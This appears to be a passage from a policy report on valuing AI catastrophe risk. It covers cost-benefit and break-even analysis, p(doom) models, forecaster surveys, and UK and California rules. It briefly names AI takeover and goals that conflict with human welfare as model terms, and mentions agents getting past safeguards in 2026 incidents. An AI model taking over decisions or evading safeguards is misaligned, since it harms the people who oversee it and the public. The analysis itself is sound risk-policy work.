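The baseline result also looks too high given the paper's own inputs, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This costs someone who consumes $56,000 a year about $88,000 over the decade, but at $10 million per life, the 0.33-percentage-point reduction is worth only about $33,000. The likely cause is a unit mismatch. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 ten-year periods of consumption, but Jones uses 180 in a model whose periods last ten years.

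Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. A 1 percent risk would then justify no spending in the baseline, a 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP, and a 10 percent risk would justify 15.8 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, so his case for very large spending could still hold, but it would persuade only readers who accept risks of that size or think money is far more effective than he assumes.

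Nobody knows how effective spending is at reducing the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion reduces it by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same sum reduces it by less than 0.005 percentage points. The two papers consider different spending packages and different risks, but the gap of more than twentyfold is much larger than any dispute about the value of a life, and neither paper has data that could narrow it.

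### Growth against extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the sake of faster growth. The term "p(doom)" is slang among AI researchers for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They break it into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The four probabilities are that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that it begins with good goals but nobody can correct them when they go wrong (p₄). The model then adds up people's discounted satisfaction from consumption under each outcome. The economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover, but with one it might grow by 30 percent a year unless and until humanity dies out.

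Their results depend mainly on risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, so satisfaction can grow without limit. If θ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and people near it gain little from becoming richer. With a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, the two values of θ give extremely different results.

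| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.00115% |
| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | 42 years after takeover | 379 years after takeover |

Growiec and Prettner regard θ = 2 as realistic and conclude that society should build such an AI only if it is almost perfectly safe. But the tiny percentage also depends on how far above bare subsistence people start, c₀. For θ = 2, their formulas reduce to approximately:

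Acceptable risk ≈ 0.54 / c₀

An acceptable risk of 0.00115 percent implies that initial consumption, c₀, is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, apparently because it is measured in dollars against a subsistence level of $1 a year. People would then value a year of life at about 47,000 times their annual consumption. Spread over 40 remaining years, Jones's $10 million per life is only about 4.5 times annual consumption. Setting c₀ to match that raises the acceptable risk to about 10 percent, so "one in a hundred thousand" is not a robust result. Risk aversion still matters a great deal, since the acceptable risk for θ = 1 would be about 80 percent.

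For θ = 1, they also calculate that people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The calculation assumes that the economy grows by 30 percent a year, so after seven years the 12.5 percent that people keep would exceed everything they consume today.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from such figures that current spending on AI safety is far too low. They may be right, but they estimate what people would pay to eliminate a risk and don't model how much spending would reduce it. If nobody knew how to make AI safer, people would be willing to pay just as much to eliminate the risk, but the right budget could be close to zero.

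### Forecasters who think a catastrophe is unlikely

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, more than 200 people spent four months forecasting catastrophes and human extinction. They included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting ordinary events. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

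| AI risk | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

An online post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' numbers. It values a reduction of 1 percent of the risk, which for an AI catastrophe by 2050 means going from 0.73 to about 0.723 percent. With about 375 million Americans in 2050, the calculation is:

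0.73% × 10% × 375 million ≈ 274,000 expected deaths

274,000 × 1% × $7 million / 1.03²⁸ ≈ $8.4 billion

That is about $300 million a year over 28 years. The author warns that the calculations have not been checked, although this figure can be reproduced. It is a low estimate because it assumes that every catastrophe kills exactly 10 percent of people. The same reduction in the risk of extinction by 2050 is worth $3.4 billion.

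Low probabilities therefore reduce the value proportionally but don't make it negligible. Ord put worldwide spending on AI risk at $10 million to $50 million in 2020, well below $300 million. With the domain experts' estimate of 5 percent, the value for the United States would be about $57 billion, or $2 billion a year. But the post does not estimate the cost of a 1 percent reduction, so a low forecast can justify a budget only if there is also a cheap way to reduce the risk.

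### Prices from small risks

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from studies of small risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. Extinction would kill everyone at once, so critics doubt that the same value applies.

Shulman and Thornley have a good answer on individual deaths. Their package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or 1 in 18,000 a year, which is similar to the risks in those studies and far from asking what someone would accept for certain death. Jones's example of paying $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk stretches the method further, since that is more than a year of GDP per person. His full model partly allows for this by treating each further cut in consumption as a greater loss.

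The price still leaves out whatever is especially bad about everyone dying together. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that people should fear a shared risk more than an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. They also note that the leaders of AI companies, who may take the gamble on everyone's behalf, probably tolerate more risk than most people. People may pay for their own safety partly to protect a family that would outlive them, a motive that would not apply to extinction. On balance, the standard value is probably too low for anyone who cares about humanity's survival as well as their own, but it is a reasonable starting point for a government that counts only its present citizens.

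### Whose probabilities to use

Growiec and Prettner list experts whose estimates of p(doom) run from 0 to almost 100 percent. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI researchers' answers in one survey changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly. They argue that their conclusion doesn't need precise estimates, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value.

That is only partly right, because a package cannot remove more risk than exists. The superforecasters put the risk by 2030, from all causes, at 0.85 percent for a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people and 0.01 percent for extinction. An event that kills 5 billion people lies between the two. If its probability is 0.5 percent, the package has to remove a fifth of the risk to lower it by 0.1 percentage points. If its probability is 0.05 percent, a reduction that large is impossible.

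Defenders of these calculations also argue that an unbiased estimate, even a speculative one, is as likely to be too low as too high. This is a fair reply to an official who enters zero because the estimate is uncertain. It does not help anyone choose between 0.73 and 5 percent, since each group of forecasters would say the other is biased.

### The UK's share of a global benefit

A country that reduces a global risk pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Critics of Shulman and Thornley have used the UK as an example. It has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values a statistical life at about £2 million, or $2.6 million at $1.30 to the pound. The same 0.1-point reduction would be worth:

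0.1% × 5/9 × 66 million ≈ 36,300 lives

36,300 × $2.6 million / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $48 billion

The critics gave a lower estimate, with a benefit 25 times smaller than in the United States. That is about right if the American value is $11.8 million but too pessimistic if it is $7 million. At the 3.5 percent discount rate that British officials used for their AI white paper, the benefit rises to $67 billion. Under every estimate, the UK would lose heavily by paying $400 billion alone.

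Spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile for the UK. At $48 billion per 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, spending $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.02 points, or 1 in 4,800. That is a much larger reduction than the 1 in 65,000 needed in the American case, but a cheaper programme would need a smaller one.

Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost. Their example is a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures but worthwhile for a group of countries. If every life in the world were valued at the American figure of $7 million, a 1 percent cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe would be worth $217 billion by the superforecasters' numbers, about 26 times the benefit to Americans alone.

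Each country would prefer the others to pay for AI safety research. Supporters point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, where the United States had reason to act alone and even more reason to act if others joined. AI safety research could be similar, because the benefit to the United States is large enough to justify substantial spending whatever other countries do. Smaller countries have a much weaker reason to act first.

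### The cost of waiting

A measure that slows AI also delays any benefits it would bring. Jones's 2025 model leaves this out by assuming that AI arrives anyway, and research funding need not slow AI. Delay matters much more for licensing, limits on computing power or a pause.

By Shulman and Thornley's figures, about 6.45 percent of Americans will die of other causes over the next decade, or roughly 0.65 percent a year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 213,000 additional American deaths, more than the 181,500 that their package is supposed to prevent. Many of those people would be old, so the loss in years of life would be smaller. This rough comparison also assumes that AI would save this many lives soon after it arrives, and there is no direct evidence that it would.

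The most prominent valuation from 2026 is about this trade-off. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only effects on people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that is otherwise fatal. In the simplest version, a risk is worth taking if it raises average life expectancy:

Highest acceptable risk = 1 − (years left without AI / years left if AI goes well)

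If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, the highest acceptable risk is about 97 percent. High risks are often still acceptable in Bostrom's later models, which account for discounting, the declining value of extra years and progress in safety. However, the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

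The 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence only doubled people's remaining years, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula would be 50 percent. If it added ten years, the limit would be 20 percent. The formula also compares taking the risk now with never taking it, but a government can wait while researchers make the technology safer. If 0.65 percent of the population dies during each year of waiting, then even if AI would prevent all of those deaths, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as each year of research cuts the risk by more than 0.65 percentage points.

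In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic argued that the paper's calculation assumes away most moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the paper's standpoint as the whole truth, but thought it worth studying as part of a more complex view. He had warned in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his post introducing the paper, that choosing the best timeline would require considering other important factors.

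Economists also disagree about the direction of the effect. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes work in which faster progress can lower existential risk by bringing safety technology sooner. It also summarises a 2024 paper by Jones in which the benefits of explosive growth outweigh the risk of extinction only if extra consumption keeps nearly all its value or AI greatly extends life. The methods used by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley can include the cost of delay, but an analyst would have to estimate how long a rule delays AI, how many lives AI would save in that time, and how much safer AI would be at the end.

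## Break-even calculations for actual AI rules

A break-even calculation works out how much a measure would have to reduce the risk for its benefits to equal its costs. It does not require an estimate of the actual reduction, which is the weakest input in the academic valuations. None of the official assessments does this calculation for a catastrophe, but some contain enough figures for a reader to do it. The examples below are illustrative because they combine official costs with assumed losses.

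### The UK's options 2 and 3

In the 2023 UK assessment, DSIT gave option 2 (principles and a central team) a net present value of −£351.1 million and option 3 (rules copied from the 2021 draft of the AI Act) −£7,510.1 million. The difference is £7,159 million over ten years. Dividing it by the present value of £1 a year for ten years, at a 3.5 percent discount rate, gives an equal yearly cost:

(1 − 1.035⁻¹⁰) / 0.035 ≈ 8.32

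£7,159 million / 8.32 ≈ £860 million a year

£860 million / £1 trillion ≈ 0.086 percentage points a year

If a catastrophe would cost the UK £1 trillion and the options' other unpriced benefits are equal, option 3 has to cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points more than option 2 to break even with it. The required reduction is inversely proportional to the assumed loss.

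| Loss to the UK | Break-even cut, option 2 over no action | Break-even cut, option 3 over option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 billion | 0.042 points | 0.86 points |
| £1 trillion | 0.0042 points | 0.086 points |
| £10 trillion | 0.00042 points | 0.0086 points |
| £132 trillion | 0.00003 points | 0.00065 points |

The last row covers the death of the whole population, 66 million people valued at £2 million each. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Spread evenly over the period, AI's share is 0.04 percent a year. Option 3 would break even by removing less than a fiftieth of that risk, but almost any rule would look worthwhile against a loss this large.

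The yearly cost is approximate. DSIT used 2019 prices and discounted to 2020, although it expected the rules to start in 2023. If the ten years of costs run from 2023 to 2032, the same total comes to about £920 million a year. If prices have risen by a quarter since 2019, a £1 trillion loss today is £800 billion in DSIT's prices, which raises the break-even figure by another quarter. DSIT may also have overstated option 3's compliance cost by a factor of two or more, which would lower the break-even figure. As a rough check on the yearly cost, DSIT's yearly figures for direct costs to business are £834.3 million for option 3 and £29.7 million for option 2, a difference of about £805 million.

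These corrections matter much less than whether option 3 would reduce the risk at all. The 2021 draft regulated AI by its use, so a company could have trained a model that helps people make biological weapons without triggering the main requirements, as long as nobody sold it for a listed use. A British rule also has limited influence over a model trained in California or China, unless the developer changes the model everywhere to keep its British customers.

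If option 3 has no effect on catastrophic risk, it never breaks even on these grounds, however large the loss. This can't be seen from the formula, which doesn't include how the rule works. The imagined rule for ten frontier developers, at £10 million each a year, would need to cut the probability of a £1 trillion loss by only 0.01 percentage points, and it would at least apply to the right companies.

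### SB 53 with and without private costs

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe partly by a threshold of $1 billion in property damage, and the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on the law. Using only those two figures:

$2 million / $1 billion = 0.2 percentage points a year

The law would break even if it prevented one threshold-sized event every 500 years. But this excludes developers' costs, for which there is no official estimate. The table shows results for a range of these costs, assuming that the law covers ten developers.

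| Assumed yearly cost per developer | Total with state costs | Break-even, $1 billion loss | Break-even, $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $2 million | 0.2 points | 0.0002 points |
| $500,000 | $7 million | 0.7 points | 0.0007 points |
| $5 million | $52 million | 5.2 points | 0.0052 points |
| $20 million | $202 million | 20.2 points | 0.0202 points |

The low end is plausible if developers already do most of what the law requires and only have to document it. The high end is plausible if the law stops them from dropping expensive security work, or if a disclosure delays a release. Counting only the state's costs could therefore understate the law's total cost by a factor of anywhere from 3.5 to about 100. In the bottom row, SB 53 can break even on billion-dollar events only if they would otherwise happen at least about once every five years.

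The break-even point depends even more on the assumed size of the loss than on the bill's cost, because most of the concern behind the bill was about events far above the $1 billion threshold. If the loss would be $1 trillion, even the most expensive version of the bill would break even by reducing the annual probability of that loss by only about 1 in 5,000.

### Asking experts what a rule would achieve

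Both examples give the required cut in probability but no way to tell whether the rule achieves it. When there are no data, researchers usually turn to expert elicitation, asking specialists for probabilities under stated conditions.

Perhaps the most useful attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert's answer was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, then fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. At the illustrative $5 million per death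 used earlier, the safeguards are worth:

1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points

0.85% × 100,000 deaths × $5 million = $4.25 billion a year

This is much closer to what an assessor needs than a general estimate of doom, because it covers specific measures and a specific harm. But the forecasters judged the measures together, so the benefit can't be divided between the screening law and the AI companies' safeguards. The difference between two medians also may not be the reduction that the typical expert expects. The full $4.25 billion arises only if AI gives amateurs that ability. The fuller description of the safeguards also includes keeping model weights private, which would impose a cost on everyone who uses open models.

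Forecasters have underestimated AI in one case and overestimated it in another. Most participants in that study did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people about a later experiment, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 12 percent would complete the three core tasks with only the internet, and 27 percent if they also had AI models. The actual results were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate.

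The result slightly lowered the median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent among those who answered both surveys. Before they saw the result, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. If an outbreak would kill 100,000 people and each death is again valued at $5 million, eliminating the risk would be worth $25 million a year at the bottom of that range and $5 billion at the top. Experiments like this are probably the best way to narrow such a range, but they go out of date quickly, and this one used models from the summer of 2025.

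A much larger survey covers more kinds of risk but is less specific about policy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Their definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years.

| Risk | Business as usual | With "pragmatic mitigations" |
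|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

A fall of 9.5 points over five years is roughly 2 points a year, over 20 times the cut that option 3 needs to break even against a £1 trillion loss. If a catastrophe caused $100 billion in losses, that yearly fall would be worth about $2 billion worldwide. But an official could hardly use this estimate in an assessment. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also told the experts to assume that the efforts were "cost-effective", which is what officials use a cost-benefit analysis to find out.

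The most dramatic figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It involves a regime in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which borrows the example, such a regime cuts the probability of catastrophe during a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities from 75 to about 40 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds a lower case that starts at 25 percent and assumes the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard, a measure of risk that adds up over time:

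Cumulative hazard = −ln(1 − probability)

75% to 40%: hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51, a cut of 63 percent

25% to 10%: hazard falls from 0.29 to 0.11, also a cut of 63 percent

Either drop is more than a hundred times the yearly cut that option 3 needs. Both works rightly describe the numbers as scenario inputs, not estimates of catastrophe risk. They are useful for comparing policies within the scenario, but an official who copied the 35-point drop into an impact assessment would be assuming that the rule works.

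The choice of experts can also determine the answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. They may still be right, but a department could therefore shift its baseline a long way by changing whom it invites.

### Risk models and incident records

A risk model breaks the question into smaller ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime, each with the same basic structure:

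Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each try ten attacks a year, 2 percent of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The yearly damage is $100 million, and a rule that cut the success rate to 1.5 percent would save $25 million a year. Someone who doubts the benefit can say which of the four inputs is wrong, which is much harder with a single estimate of catastrophe.

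Murray and colleagues broke an attack's chance of success down by step and estimated how it changes as AI systems score better on two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the estimated damage. They rightly point out that current company safety frameworks trigger safeguards when a model passes a capability test but don't measure the risk itself, so nobody knows how much the safeguards reduce it. Their own estimates are not yet reliable enough to provide that measurement. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, language models playing the part of experts provided estimates at larger scale, and the report advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

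Cybercrime has a record of past losses. For events without one, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link the conditions that would lead to a catastrophe and give each a range of probabilities. An assessor could then ask which link a rule would weaken. The probabilities usually come from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure for reducing overconfidence, in which experts investigate, discuss and then give estimates with confidence intervals.

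These risk estimates are modeled on nuclear safety, where a 1975 reactor study broke a major accident down into component failures and estimated the probability of each. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the same is not true of general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. They also note that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice call for risk assessment but largely leave the method undefined, and that there is no consensus on which method is best. Two developers could therefore comply fully but publish estimates that can't be compared.

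Incident records are the other possible source. Several security incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an incident is good evidence that one step in a causal chain can happen. If an agent gets past a particular safeguard, an assessor should raise the probability of that step, and can check whether the proposed rule would have required a better safeguard. Officials had much less evidence to work with in 2021 or 2023.

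The public record of incidents is not evidence of how often agents misbehave unless someone also counts the runs in which nothing happened. It probably also leaves out incidents that companies missed or kept quiet. A successful reporting law could increase the number of recorded incidents even while making AI safer.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. To rule out a yearly risk of 0.09 percent with 95 percent confidence from the record alone, one would need:

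ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0009) ≈ 3,300 years without a catastrophe

Analysts can try to work around this by counting near misses. Suppose there are 20 serious incidents a year and 1 in 10,000 would become a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 0.2 percent, and a rule that prevents half the incidents cuts it by 0.1 percentage points, slightly more than option 3 needs in the £1 trillion case. If the true fraction is 1 in a million, the same rule cuts the risk by only 0.001 points. Incident records can help analysts estimate the number of incidents, and perhaps the share a rule would prevent, but not the fraction that would become catastrophes.

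### Proposals to change the review

Livermore's proposed review of catastrophic risks, published by the Institute for Law & AI, is meant to prompt agencies when none of them has proposed a rule. They may need prompting because, in his view, the idea that agencies seize every chance to regulate is a caricature.

OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal rules, would work with an interagency group and take at least one round of public comments. It could recommend regulations, research funding or new laws. After clearing what he calls a backlog of neglected risks, it would move to regular updates. He cites Obama's review of existing regulations as a precedent because it led agencies to adopt reforms that produced substantial savings. OIRA is already overstretched, so he would ask Congress for more staff.

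Livermore argues that some available steps against catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, would pass a cost-benefit test even with current methods. This is hard to verify for AI because estimates of the steps' effectiveness are missing. The review could still be worth having because it would give someone the job of commissioning those estimates. Similarly, a US government interagency group worked on a shared estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

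Another concern is that cost-benefit review would block a frontier AI rule after an agency had written one. An investigation from 2024 looked for the points at which this could happen. It began with the worry that the method might emphasise costs, such as slower innovation, over the harm that a rule prevents. The author later came to doubt that the method is skewed in this way, and judged review unlikely to stop such a rule, for three main reasons:

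- OIRA rarely kills rules. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent during its review, often for political or other reasons, and it formally returns fewer than 1 percent.
- Most analyses are too thin to decide anything. Of 167 major rules from 2015 to 2018, only 22 percent put figures on at least some costs and some benefits.
- Courts mostly ask whether the agency gave a reason for its choices. In a 2013 case on financial data, a federal appeals court held that agencies need not "measure the immeasurable".

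Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA under Obama, has argued that courts should uphold even a $600 million rule against financial crises without a figure for its benefits, though he thought a break-even analysis would be best. The Diffusion rule on chip exports is a similar case, since the administration issued it without publishing an estimate of lost sales.

The author acknowledged that the conclusion was uncertain, and some of it is now out of date. The research took place under Biden, and just before publication the Supreme Court ended a major doctrine of deference to agencies, so some judges may now examine an agency's economics more closely. Caps on total regulatory costs, which Trump used in his first term, could be a bigger obstacle than cost-benefit analysis because they don't take benefits into account. OIRA can also weaken a rule without blocking it by asking for a cheaper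 version, and an agency with no figure for the benefits would find it hard to defend the original.

A modest reform would require a break-even figure for any rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. The draft of the 2023 federal guidance suggested this for cases where analysts can estimate the size of a disaster but not how much a rule changes its probability. The 2003 version, which is back in force, also provides for break-even analysis, so agencies could do it now. But a break-even figure can make a useless rule look worthwhile, as option 3 shows, so it should come with an explanation of which step towards the catastrophe the rule would block.

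Some recent proposals would replace the comparison of costs and benefits with a limit on risk. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define an acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it. Saeri and colleagues argue that many existing frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Such a limit mainly changes who loses when the evidence is poor. Under cost-benefit analysis, an official who cannot show that a rule works may have to drop it, whereas under a risk limit, a developer who cannot show that a model is safe may have to hold it back.

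Opponents can reasonably object that somebody still has to estimate the risk from each AI model, and the laboratory trial is a warning that experts can badly overestimate a danger. A limit that is too strict could delay useful medicines or software for years, and regulators who never compare costs with benefits would not notice. CFG's account partly answers this objection, because agencies in the other industries weigh a technology's advantages when they set the limit. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation alongside the risk models, tiered disclosure, and institutions that keep the risk models up to date. These measures would cost money, but a few million dollars a year spent on better estimates is small compared with the £7 billion gap between the UK's options.
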